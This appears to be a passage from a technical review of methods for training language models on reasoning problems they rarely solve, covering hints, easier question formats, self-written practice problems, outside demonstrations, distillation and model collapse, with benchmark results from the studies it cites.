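The developer removes the hint before training because users' questions won't come with one. But the model wrote the solution with the hint in its prompt, so some of the tokens may be very unlikely without it. SFT concentrates on those tokens because low-probability tokens account for most of the loss. They may contain the insight the model was missing, or the model may have just copied them from the hint. Some RL methods avoid this mismatch between prompts by keeping the hint during training, and rely on the model to apply what it learns to the question without the hint.

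### Working backwards from the answer

STaR (Zelikman et al.) uses the simplest version, called rationalization. When the model fails a question, it tries again with the correct answer in the prompt and must write reasoning that leads to that answer. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt marks the right option "(CORRECT)". For word problems, it gives the numerical answer in parentheses after the question. If the new output ends in the right answer, it is added to the training set with the hint removed, as though the model had solved the question unaided.

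Hints are meant to make the model sample from q, the E-step's distribution over reasoning conditioned on the correct answer. Rejection sampling draws from q by discarding wrong outputs. If a hinted model sampled from q exactly, one hinted attempt would yield the same kind of training data as an average of 1/p ordinary attempts, where p is the probability that an ordinary attempt is correct.

But putting the answer in the prompt only approximates this distribution. Suppose a sound solution has a probability of 0.1% without the hint and 10% with it, while a bluff that jumps to the right answer has a probability of 0.001% without the hint and 40% with it. Rejection sampling would collect 100 sound solutions for every bluff, but hinted sampling would collect four bluffs for every sound solution. In principle, a developer could correct for this by weighting each solution by its probability without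 the hint divided by its probability with it, but STaR doesn't do this.

Hints helped most with addition. GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right before training and 32% after one round with hints. It also learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, instead of one length after another. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of one- to five-digit sums right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the intermediate steps. In another experiment, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training data partway through. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

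On CommonsenseQA, hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. Hinted solutions covered 8.5% of the training questions. The share that the model solved without a hint also rose, from 69.7% to 78.2%, so the hinted solutions seem to have helped with other questions too. Hints helped more when the fine-tuning data left out the solved examples, raising accuracy from 60.9% to 69.9%.

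On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% without hints to 10.7% with them, or about eight more of the 1,319 test questions. The run with hints also had 12 more rounds. Hinted solutions covered just 1.2% of the training questions, or about 90.

The difference between addition and word problems is probably that the answer reveals more about the steps in addition. When GPT-J works out 624 + 259, each line it writes contains one more digit of the result, so knowing that the sum is 883 gives it part of every line. Knowing that the bakery takes in 28 dollars is little help in working out what to subtract or divide.

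Rationalization needs only an answer key, and it can produce training examples even for questions that a model never solves unaided. GPT-J's accuracy on the longer sums, for example, was close to zero at the start. But passing the checker becomes much weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because the model can copy the answer from the prompt. In the Bayes calculation for false positives, the chance that an unsound solution passes can approach 1, even when the answer is a number that is hard to guess. If a hinted model reasons soundly 30% of the time and otherwise copies, only 30% of the kept solutions are sound.

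Singh and colleagues objected that rationalization greatly increased the number of false positives, and ReST-EM doesn't use it. Zelikman and colleagues had seen a mild form of this problem when the model added numbers, where mistakes in the working were less likely to lead to a wrong sum if the model had the hint. They also warned that if the answers in a dataset reflect a social bias, rationalization can draw out biased reasoning that the model would not have produced on its own.

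### Starting from part of a human solution

A model given the opening of a solution usually still has to find the answer itself. Qu and colleagues use such openings in POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), an RL method. For each hard problem, they cut a human-written solution at several evenly spaced points and had the base model continue from each one. They kept the shortest opening from which the model reached the right answer at least once. If no opening worked, they chose a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

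The training set contains every problem twice, once with the human-written opening and an instruction to build on it, and once without either. RL then trains the model on its own continuations. The human text appears only in the prompt, so RL never trains the model to reproduce it.

Practice with an opening can help the model solve a problem without one, even though the model rarely writes such an opening itself. Qu and colleagues explain that the model first learns to finish the problem from a promising intermediate point. An unaided attempt then only has to reach a similar point, because the model can already continue from there. Models that write long reasoning also tend to go back and recheck earlier steps, which gives them practice on parts of the solution closer to the original question.

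They tested this explanation by instructing the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the opening. The model solved more problems with openings than before, but its pass@32 on the same problems without openings fell. This is what the explanation predicts, since the new instruction discouraged the rechecking.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct without and with the openings. Every figure comes from tests in which the model had no hints.

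| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% | 31.0% → 37.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easier | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% | 37.2% → 38.1% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easier | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% | 37.0% → 40.5% |

Openings raised pass@1 only slightly when the model trained on hard problems alone. They helped much more when the training set also included easier problems, which otherwise held back progress on the hard ones. The model trained on the hard problems in the table, so the results on HMMT, a mathematics competition, are better evidence of general improvement.

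The human solutions were far less useful as training targets. SFT on the full solutions left the model at 2.0% on the hard problems and lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in style between human solutions and the model's reasoning.

POPE needs a full solution to every problem, and the model must be able to continue from the opening of that solution to a correct answer. The experiments don't test POPE at a true success rate of zero, since the base model's success rate on the hard problems was 0.57% in fresh attempts. Qu and colleagues expect that openings may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

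### Plans that the model writes for itself

In SAGE, Liao and colleagues give the model a plan instead of an opening. The model being trained reads a reference solution and condenses it into a short description of the procedure, at one of three levels of detail. It first makes eight attempts without a plan (four for Qwen3). If all fail, it tries again with the least detailed plan, and it moves to a more detailed one, if any remains, each time a whole group of attempts fails. Training uses the first group that contains a success. The model writes new plans as its weights change, and the plan stays in the prompt when RL updates the weights.

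A plan can also reveal too much. GRPO gets no signal when every attempt in a group succeeds, so a plan that raises the success rate to 99% helps it as little as one that leaves the rate at 1%. Filtered SFT doesn't have this limit because it trains on every correct output, but a more detailed plan leaves less for the model to work out itself.

The reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. The first five rows of the table give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last two give the share of training questions for which no sample was correct.

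| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 8.2% | 23.2% | 41.5% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| GRPO with hints from GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Never solved, GRPO | 40.2% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Never solved, SAGE | 30.0% | 8.2% | 1.0% |

The model's own plans worked better than hints from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. Liao and colleagues suspect that the hints revealed too much, because the models that trained with them explored less. In a separate test, the model scored 2.0 points higher with plans written during training than with a stock of ten plans per question written beforehand.

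Some of SAGE's advantage may come from extra sampling, since its training took 2.3 times as long as GRPO's. A faster version chooses the level of detail for each question based on its results in the previous pass over the data. This version took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and scored 23.0%, 41.9% and 68.9%, which is only slightly better than GRPO for the two Qwen models. Making unsolved questions usable can't fully explain SAGE's gains. For Qwen3, SAGE made only about 45 more of the 15,000 training questions usable, yet average accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Plans may also help with questions that the model solves at some points in training and fails at others.

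Liao and colleagues had the model sample with a plan but left the plan out of the update, as in rationalization. On a set of very hard questions, average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when the update included the plan.

Like POPE, SAGE needs a full solution to each question. It often fails where it is most needed. For Llama, it reduced by a quarter the share of questions that never produced a correct sample, and the remaining three-quarters of those questions still gave no training signal.

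### When a hint teaches guessing

Few experiments measure how much harm a hint does when the model copies from it. The clearest measurement comes from *Search-RSI* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to answer questions about images by looking up a chain of facts. In one example, the image shows the Allianz Arena and the question asks where the firm that designed it began. The agent has to recognize the stadium, find its architects, Herzog & de Meuron, and look up the city where they founded the firm, Basel.

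The agent first makes four attempts at each task. If all four fail, it gets up to four more with a hint that lists the chain of facts behind the question. The developers have this chain because they generated the question from a database of linked facts. Lv and colleagues write that the hint never contains the answer, but the prompt they print lists every item in the chain, including the last, which is the answer. An agent could therefore copy the answer from the hint without searching.

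To prevent this, they keep an attempt only if each hidden item in the chain appears in a search result before the agent writes it. They also discard attempts that mention the hint. They then delete the hint and fine-tune the agent on its own reasoning and search commands, leaving the retrieved text out of the loss. Finally, they train the agent with RL.

One experiment varied the hint for a 9-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of failed tasks that yielded training examples in the last round, and the agent's average accuracy on six benchmarks after training.

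| Hint on the second attempt | Failed tasks that yielded examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempts | None | 67.1% |
| No hint | 9% | 67.2% |
| The chain from a different task | 3% | 67.1% |
| Only the relations, such as "architect of" | 27% | 68.3% |
| The full chain | 41% | 69.1% |
| The full chain, without the check on search results | 58% | 67.5% |

Removing the check produced about 5,600 examples instead of 4,000, but cut the gain in accuracy from 2.0 points to 0.4. Lv and colleagues explain that the additional examples named items before the agent had looked them up, so training on them taught the agent to guess. On the tasks the model could not solve at the start, accuracy was 48.8% without hinted examples, 54.6% with checked ones and 50.8% with unchecked ones.

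The agent also got better at using hints as training went on. The share of failed tasks that yielded examples rose from 17% in the first round to 41% in the last, but it stayed near 18% when the original model wrote all the examples. Using a stronger, 27-billion-parameter agent to write them raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Four failures are weak evidence that a task is impossible, since 9% of second attempts succeeded without a hint. Lv and colleagues retested a sample of tasks 32 times each and found that 12.6% of those the model had failed on all four attempts had success rates of 25% or more. The results therefore cover both very hard tasks and easier ones that the model had failed by chance.

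The check works because the agent doesn't write the search results. A mathematical solution has no such independent record, so a developer can find out whether a final answer of "28" follows from the earlier steps only by examining the reasoning, which requires a step-level checker.

### Wrong answers as hints

A hint made from the model's own failures can't reveal a full solution, and making it requires only the checker. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such hints in an RL method called LTE (learning from trial and error). When all eight attempts at a question fail, LTE adds the wrong final answers to the prompt with a warning not to repeat them. If some attempts hit the token limit, LTE also adds an instruction to reason concisely. The model then makes eight more attempts, and any correct ones replace randomly chosen failures in the group.

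A simple calculation shows when such a hint should help. Suppose it stops the model from giving the listed answers and leaves the relative odds of all other answers unchanged. If the listed answers had a combined probability of m, the success rate rises from p to

p / (1 − m).

If a model is right 1% of the time and gives one of the listed wrong answers 90% of the time, the hint raises its success rate to 10%. If its mistakes are more varied and the listed ones make up only 10% of its answers, the rate rises to 1.1%. These hints should therefore help most on questions where the model keeps making the same mistake, which Deng and colleagues found on some hard problems. Under these assumptions, a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

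Tang and colleagues prove that the hint raises the chance of success if the model follows the instruction to avoid the listed answers and the hint does little harm to the rest of its reasoning.

For Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0% |
| GRPO with eight more attempts but no hint | 41.7% |
| More attempts, asking only for concise reasoning | 44.5% |
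| More attempts, listing only the wrong answers | 47.2% |
| LTE, with both | 49.0% |

Extra attempts alone lowered accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model but raised it from 34.8% to 36.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, so differences of about two points may be noise. LTE's advantage is larger than that. LTE took about 30% longer to train than GRPO, but an earlier LTE checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model, taken after the same training time as GRPO, reached 48.6%. With GRPO, the number of training questions that the smaller model got wrong on every attempt stopped falling after about 150 steps, while with LTE it continued to fall.

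LTE removes the hint before updating the model, a step that lowered accuracy in the SAGE experiment. To compensate, it weights each token partly by how likely the model is to write it without the hint. Text that depends heavily on the hint then has little influence on the update, whereas ordinary SFT would concentrate on it. When Tang and colleagues left out the weighting, the model learned almost nothing.

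Tang and colleagues also compared LTE with EvoCoT, which uses the correct answer as a hint and so resembles rationalization. EvoCoT scored 37.9% with the larger model, below ordinary GRPO. This is weak evidence against using the answer as a hint, because they suspect that EvoCoT's training settings didn't suit the Qwen3 models.

Listing wrong answers works best when there are many possible answers. On a five-choice question, ruling out three wrong options leaves two, so a blind guess is right half the time. On a yes-or-no question, ruling out the wrong answer reveals the right one. LTE also needs answers short enough to list. For programs or tasks with many steps, Tang and colleagues suggest having a model summarize what went wrong in each failed attempt, but they haven't tested this.

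### Revising a failed attempt

The model can also work from the whole failed attempt instead of just its final answer. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) add the sentence "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over" to attempts the checker finds wrong, and "Let me rephrase the above solution" to those it finds correct. The model then continues, and they keep the result if the new answer is correct.

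The model is fine-tuned on about 6,000 of these sequences in two ways. In the first, the prompt includes the attempt and the added sentence, and the target is the revision. In the second, the prompt contains only the question, and the target is the attempt, the added sentence and the revision. The second method also makes the wrong attempt more likely, but it trains the model to detect a mistake and start again without outside help.

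This worked much better than the STaR baseline for self-correction that Kumar and colleagues tested, which often changed right answers to wrong ones. One likely reason is that the added sentence states whether the first attempt was right, so the model is less likely to replace a correct solution. On AIME 2024 problems, revising with this information raised the base Qwen model's accuracy by only 1.1 points and the fine-tuned model's by 5.0 points.

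The fine-tuned model writes very long answers because it often makes an attempt and then revises it. A second stage of training shortens them. The model writes one answer to each new question, and a fixed copy of the model from the end of the first stage receives that answer and the checker's verdict. The copy gives a probability for every possible next token at each point in the answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards these. This halved the length of the answers in experiments by He and colleagues.

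With a similar amount of computation for each method, average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks was:

| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| First stage only | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Both stages | 60.3% | 51.5% |

In the second stage, a wrong answer changes the model even if the model never answers that question correctly. Rejection sampling and GRPO would provide no training signal on such a question. But the change is useful only if the fixed copy can identify the error. The verdict contains very little information, so the copy is least likely to do this on questions far beyond the model's ability.

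These results don't show whether the method works at very low success rates, because both base models were fairly strong. The closest evidence comes from AMOBench, a set of olympiad-level problems on which Olmo started at 1.3%. Rejection sampling fine-tuning raised this to 2.3% and the two-stage method raised it to 5.5%, but the training questions came from elsewhere and included many that the model could already solve.

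## Easier questions and solutions from outside the model

Hints add information to the prompt but leave the question unchanged. A developer can also make the question easier until the model sometimes answers it correctly, or keep the question and get a solution from a person or a stronger model. Easier questions still let the model train on its own solutions, but it may practise a different skill from the one the original question needs. An outside solution answers the original question, but it may be so unlike the model's own output that training on it makes the model worse.

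### The same question in an easier format

Chen and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 64 times out of 64 and changed only their format. Their method, Cog-DRIFT, uses three easier formats:

- **Four choices:** the prompt lists the correct answer among three wrong ones.
- **Ten choices:** the same, with nine wrong answers.
- **Cloze:** the prompt shows part of the answer, such as the first digit of 101 and two blanks.

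For the bakery question, the four choices could be 28, 32, 42 and 168, and the cloze version could show "2_". The model has to write out the answer instead of a letter, which should make the practice more useful for the original question.

Chen and colleagues want a rewritten question to keep the same answer, be easier for the model, and teach it something that helps with the original. The four-choice versions were only slightly easier. The model got 33.8% of them right, while guessing would get 25%. Assuming the model either solved each question or guessed at random, it solved about 12% of the questions, and roughly two-thirds of its correct answers were guesses.

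Rejection sampling fine-tuning on these solutions still helped with the original questions. Accuracy on them rose from zero to 11.1% after training on the four-choice versions, 15.5% after the ten-choice versions and 18.9% after the cloze versions. The model may have memorized some answers, because it had trained on these questions. On MATH500, training on one format raised accuracy only slightly, from 78.8% to 79.8% with four choices and 80.2% with cloze. Training on both formats together raised it to 82.6%.

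The full method uses GRPO instead of SFT. Every question starts in the four-choice format and moves to the next format once at least half of the model's samples are correct, until it reaches its original form. The table shows accuracy on the hard questions in their original form and average accuracy on five other benchmarks.

| | Qwen3 4B, hard questions | Qwen3 4B, other benchmarks | Llama 3.2 3B, hard questions | Llama 3.2 3B, other benchmarks |
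|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 43.1% | 0% | 15.9% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning on cloze versions | 4.3% | 39.6% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| GRPO on the original questions | 6.4% | 39.4% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Cog-DRIFT | 10.1% | 47.1% | 8.6% | 19.6% |

The gains do carry over to the questions in their original form, but only for about one hard question in ten. Chen and colleagues don't count the hard questions as a held-out test, so memorization may explain part of this gain too. Fine-tuning on cloze versions also did much worse here than the 18.9% in the first experiment.

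Some of the improvement on other benchmarks may come from practice with multiple-choice questions. Qwen's largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, from 23.6% to 36.0%. Guessing among its four options would score 25%, which suggests that the base model had trouble with the format as well as the science. Qwen gained 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and lost 1.4 on AIME 2025, which are sets of competition problems that are not multiple-choice.

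Putting a faulty question in an easier format doesn't fix it. Of the 8,922 questions that Qwen failed 64 times, GPT-5.4 classified only 5,922 as complete and answerable. GPT-5.4's most common answer over three attempts matched the answer key on just 958, which became the training set. Some of the others may have been too hard for GPT-5.4, but many had missing information or a wrong answer in the key. Llama scored 32.2% on MATH500 after training on the 958 questions and 24.2% after training on all 8,922, while Qwen's score hardly changed.

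### Practice questions that a model writes

A model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write simple exercises on the chain rule. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tested this idea on mathematics questions that Llama 3.2 3B had failed 128 times out of 128. Their method, SOAR, uses two copies of the model:

1. The teacher copy writes sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the hard questions.
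2. For each set, the student copy trains on the new questions with RL for ten steps.
3. The student attempts 64 hard questions, and the teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy.
4. The student goes back to its earlier weights. If the teacher's average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the best student becomes the new starting point instead.

Training on the self-written questions quadrupled pass@1 and doubled pass@32 on held-out hard questions from MATH. On HARP, another set of competition problems, pass@1 doubled and pass@32 rose by 50%. Training directly on the hard questions brought only marginal gains. The starting rates were close to zero, so even a fourfold increase leaves most of these questions unsolved.

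The questions can still help when most of the teacher's answers are wrong. Sundaram and colleagues found that a clear, well-structured question mattered more than a correct answer. Ten training steps may be too few for wrong answers to do much damage, so the finding doesn't show that wrong answers are safe to use in longer training.

SOAR takes a lot of compute because it has to train a student to evaluate each set of questions. A rule that takes less compute is to keep any question the model solves in some attempts but not all. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies this rule to optimization problems, keeping those the model solves between one and seven times out of eight. It then samples the harder ones more often.

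The weakness of this rule is that a question can be difficult without being useful. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model rewarded based only on the solver's success rate ended up writing artificially complex problems. It also cites R-Zero, a system whose performance got worse after several rounds. Sundaram and colleagues found that rewarding measured progress on real questions avoided most of this instability.

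A reliable checker also helps. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), training on self-written problems works remarkably well where a program can verify the answers. In *LADDER* (2025), for example, a model writes simpler and simpler variants of an integral, and a numerical method checks each solution, so nobody has to supply an answer key for the variants.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better practice questions. In *RSIMed* (2026), which trains medical models, the model being trained tried each short-answer question eight times. It got some answers right and others wrong on 36% of the questions it had written itself, compared with 22% of those GPT-5.5 wrote. GPT-5.5's questions were often too easy. The model answered 92.5% of them correctly without looking anything up, compared with 78.7% of its own.

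### What makes an easier question useful

As the star-graph experiments showed, success on an easier question helps only if that question requires something the hard question also requires. For the bakery question, a developer could ask how many bags of 6 the bakery can fill with 42 rolls. The model would practise the division, but it also has to notice that it must subtract the discarded rolls before dividing. It could practise that step on a question about a florist who throws away wilted flowers before making bouquets.

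Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test for this connection directly in *MagicBeanStalk*. They took 98 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had failed to solve in eight attempts. For each, they wrote a simpler problem that used some of the same reasoning, checked that its solution didn't reveal the solution to the original, and put it in the prompt as an example. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once in eight attempts, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. It evidently had most of the necessary skills but didn't combine them without the example.

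One method uses stronger models to break each hard problem into up to three simpler ones, and keeps the simpler problems only if showing their solutions helps some model solve the original. It then writes harder variants of the simple problems and combines them into new problems. Finally, it keeps only the problems that the model being trained solves in some attempts but not all.

Asking a stronger model for variations of the hard problems was much less effective. In a controlled comparison, gpt-oss-120b averaged 65.3% after training on the original problems, 63.9% after training on direct variations and 69.2% after training on the combined problems. Lu and colleagues found that direct variations often changed only superficial details, such as a problem's numbers or setting.

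Another approach adjusts a problem step by step. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a teacher model write a programming problem and a student model attempt it 32 times. The teacher then makes the problem easier if every attempt failed, or harder if more than 65% succeeded. In one example, the first problem was to count the combinations of dice rolls that add up to a given total, and the student solved it in 87.5% of attempts. The teacher then limited the number of dice, which cut the success rate to 25%. Most of the first problem's solution is also part of the second's, whereas an easy and a hard problem from an ordinary collection may have nothing in common.

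The order of questions can matter too. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles with two or three people, then on ones with four or five. Average accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.8%, compared with 41.2% when the model trained on all the puzzles together. The puzzles follow the same rules whatever their size, so the result is consistent with easier questions helping when they train the skill that harder ones need.

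### Starting from demonstrations

When no suitable easier questions are available, developers often start by fine-tuning the model on worked solutions from people or a stronger model. This step, called a cold start, is meant to raise the success rate enough for the model to then learn from its own samples. If the success rate on a question rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one correct solution in eight attempts rises from 0.8% to 34%.

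*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes a recent example that uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model. The task is to turn a business problem, such as scheduling ships at a port, into a program that finds the best plan. The checker runs the program and compares the plan's cost or profit with a reference value.

The developers used 1,410 verified demonstrations. Of these, 405 came from problems that the base model never solved in any sample. Grok-4.6 helped correct these demonstrations, and people then revised them. The corrections sometimes changed the problem statement as well as the solution, so some of the failures may have come from faulty problems. Another 418 demonstrations came from problems the model solved up to 20% of the time, and 149 from problems it solved more often but not always. The remaining 438 came from problems it always solved,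 and the developers included them to preserve the model's existing skills.

The table shows results on 93 difficult test problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% | 46.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 18.8% | 33.3% |
| RL only | 33.9% | 44.1% |
| Demonstrations, then RL | 35.9% | 51.6% |

Fine-tuning on the demonstrations made the model worse, but the RL that followed more than made up for this. The model trained with both solved seven more problems within eight attempts than the model trained with RL alone. According to the report, this happened because the demonstrations disturbed the model's usual way of answering but introduced useful methods, which RL then strengthened.

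The evidence for this is limited because the two RL runs followed different schedules. On a separate validation set, after 200 RL steps, a run without demonstrations scored 48.0% and one with them scored 46.6%. The same untrained model scored anywhere from 33.9% to 40.1% in different tests on that set, so a 1.4-point difference is weak evidence that either run was better.

Demonstrations can help immediately when the model lacks basic knowledge, as Samaraweera and colleagues found with simple problems in the programming language Ballerina. On harder Ballerina problems, SFT raised accuracy only from 2.9% to 9.9%, and RL then raised it to 25.0%, so these problems seem to have required further practice. But RL lowered accuracy on the simple problems from 56.0% to 49.7%.

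*SWE-growth* (2026) found that demonstrations played a similar role in software repair. Its student model failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 tasks. After SFT on a stronger model's verified repairs for some of these tasks, the student had both successes and failures on them, which gave RL something to learn from. The student may have partly remembered the repairs, since SFT had used the same tasks.

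### Using outside solutions only where the model fails

A correct demonstration can be very unlike anything the model would write. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani et al., 2025) gives an example in which a Mistral model has to write a function that adds two lists. The reference program stores the result in a variable and then returns it, while the model's program returns it directly. Both are correct, but the model gave the reference program a log-probability of −84.3 and its own program −36.6, which makes its own about 5 × 10²⁰ times more likely. Much of the training from SFT on the reference program would go toward differences that don't affect correctness.

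Their method, S3FT, chooses the training target for each question as follows:

1. The model answers the question once. If the answer is correct, it becomes the target.
2. If it is wrong, the model sees the reference solution and rewrites it in its own words. If the rewritten solution is correct, it becomes the target.
3. Otherwise, the reference solution is the target.

Unlike rejection sampling fine-tuning, this method leaves no question out. On GSM8K, 49.5% of the targets were the model's own answers, 42.1% were rewritten references and 8.4% were the original references. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original references made up 37.4% of the targets.

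The table compares S3FT with ordinary SFT. The last two columns show average scores on four general benchmarks, which measure how much the model forgot.

| | GSM8K | MBPP | General benchmarks after GSM8K training | General benchmarks after MBPP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.3% | 22.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| SFT on references | 53.4% | 32.8% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| S3FT | 56.9% | 39.4% | 62.1% | 63.6% |

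S3FT did better on the task and caused less forgetting. A method that only rewrites references scored 54.8% on GSM8K and 35.8% on MBPP, so using the model's own correct answers helped too. But Gupta and colleagues didn't compare S3FT with simply leaving out the failed questions, so the results don't show how much the references contributed.

When the model rewrites a reference solution, it can copy the final answer, as it can with rationalization. But a full solution also includes the reasoning, so the model has to invent less of it.

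Boundary-aware curriculum RL, the method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, uses far fewer outside solutions. It has three rounds, each with three steps:

1. Sample each training question up to 256 times, and record how many samples it takes to get the first correct answer.
2. Have a teacher model write solutions to 20 to 43 questions in total. Some of these took the model between 33 and 256 samples, and at least half in most rounds remained unsolved after 256. Fine-tune the model on these solutions.
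3. Run GRPO on a range of questions hard enough to be useful but easy enough to produce some correct samples.

The table shows average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| | Base model | Ordinary RL | Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
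| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, curriculum RL raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The five base models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After curriculum RL, the models produced at least one correct answer in 226 of these cases. They also failed every attempt in 38 cases where their base models had succeeded at least once, which brought the new total of failures to 350.

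These results suggest that a few dozen outside solutions per round can help a model reach new problems, but they don't isolate the effect of those solutions, because the main comparison lacks a run with the same choice of questions but without a teacher. Ordinary RL also did unusually badly on Llama, and for Qwen3-8B it beat curriculum RL on two of the three benchmarks.

The base models may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. The DeepSeek model got only 15.2% of MATH500 right in one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, possibly because it writes long reasoning and a length limit cut off many of its answers. Luck can also raise pass@256. On AIME, 256 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the correct answer 23% of the time.

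### When outside solutions are worth using

The results of ReST-EM and S3FT suggest that when a model can already solve a question, its own solutions are usually better training material than solutions from outside. Training on large amounts of unfamiliar text can make the model worse, as SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did in the SAGE experiments.

If the model never solves a question, it has no solution of its own to compare. The options are to use an outside solution, give the model an easier question or a hint, or leave the question out. Ding, Xi and colleagues found that adding reference solutions for failed questions improved the self-training loop. The Ballerina results show how much a model can gain when it lacks basic knowledge.

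Outside help on a single step may not be enough for the hardest questions. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) measured the effect of having a stronger model replace one step in a student model's solution. This helped more in failed solutions than in successful ones. But it did little on questions where all five of the student's attempts had failed, probably because those attempts contained several mistakes.

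A full solution shows the model every step, but the model may learn only that solution. In one *SLAI T-Rex-V2* experiment, whenever every attempt at a problem failed, the developers replaced one failed attempt with a stored correct solution. This raised the model's unaided success on hard training problems from 4.4% to 37.8%, but it finished at 42.7% on the validation set, below the 48.0% reached with ordinary GRPO.

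A method that uses solutions written by another model is at least partly distillation. Samaraweera and colleagues describe a loop in which the base model corrects its own programs using error messages, but they also report that Claude Code or gpt-oss-120b wrote the training solutions, so their SFT stage is distillation. The SFT stage of boundary-aware curriculum RL is also distillation, even though it uses few solutions. Using human solutions isn't distillation, but the model is then no longer learning only from its own answers.

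In *Question Begets Question* (2026), a teacher model writes new problems and their final answers, and the student trains with RL on its own solutions. The student never imitates the teacher's reasoning, but the teacher's knowledge still affects the result through the choice of problems and the answer key.

Some methods combine RL with distillation. *Socratic-Geo* (2026) trains a student model on geometry problems. When all the student's attempts at a problem fail, the method inserts the teacher's reference solution as the only correct example, which amounts to distillation on the problems where the student's success rate is lowest. The paper nevertheless describes the method as pure RL and not distillation, on the grounds that the student never sees the teacher's solutions.

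Distillation also needs a teacher that can solve the question. Lu and colleagues used several frontier models and still had to discard the problems that none of the models solved. For such problems, a developer training one of the strongest models can use only human solutions and easier questions.

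## Model collapse and training without an answer key

Nearly all the methods described so far use a checker to remove wrong outputs. If developers skip this step and train each new model on whatever the previous one wrote, quality can steadily fall. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a degenerative process in which models' outputs pollute the training data of later models. Models lose rare outputs in early collapse, and by late collapse their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

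Model collapse happens mainly because each generation learns from a limited number of samples. If a rare outcome is missing from those samples, the next model may give it a probability of zero, and then no later generation can bring it back. Errors also build up because a model may be unable to represent its training data exactly, or because training doesn't find the best fit.

### Refitting a bell curve

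The simplest example uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. Suppose the real data have a variance of 1. Draw 100 samples, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw 100 samples from that one, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too low, by a factor of 99/100 on average. Therefore

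expected variance after t generations = 0.99ᵗ.

This leaves an average of about 37% of the variance after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. A typical run keeps less, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. Half of all runs have less than about 13% left after 100 generations.

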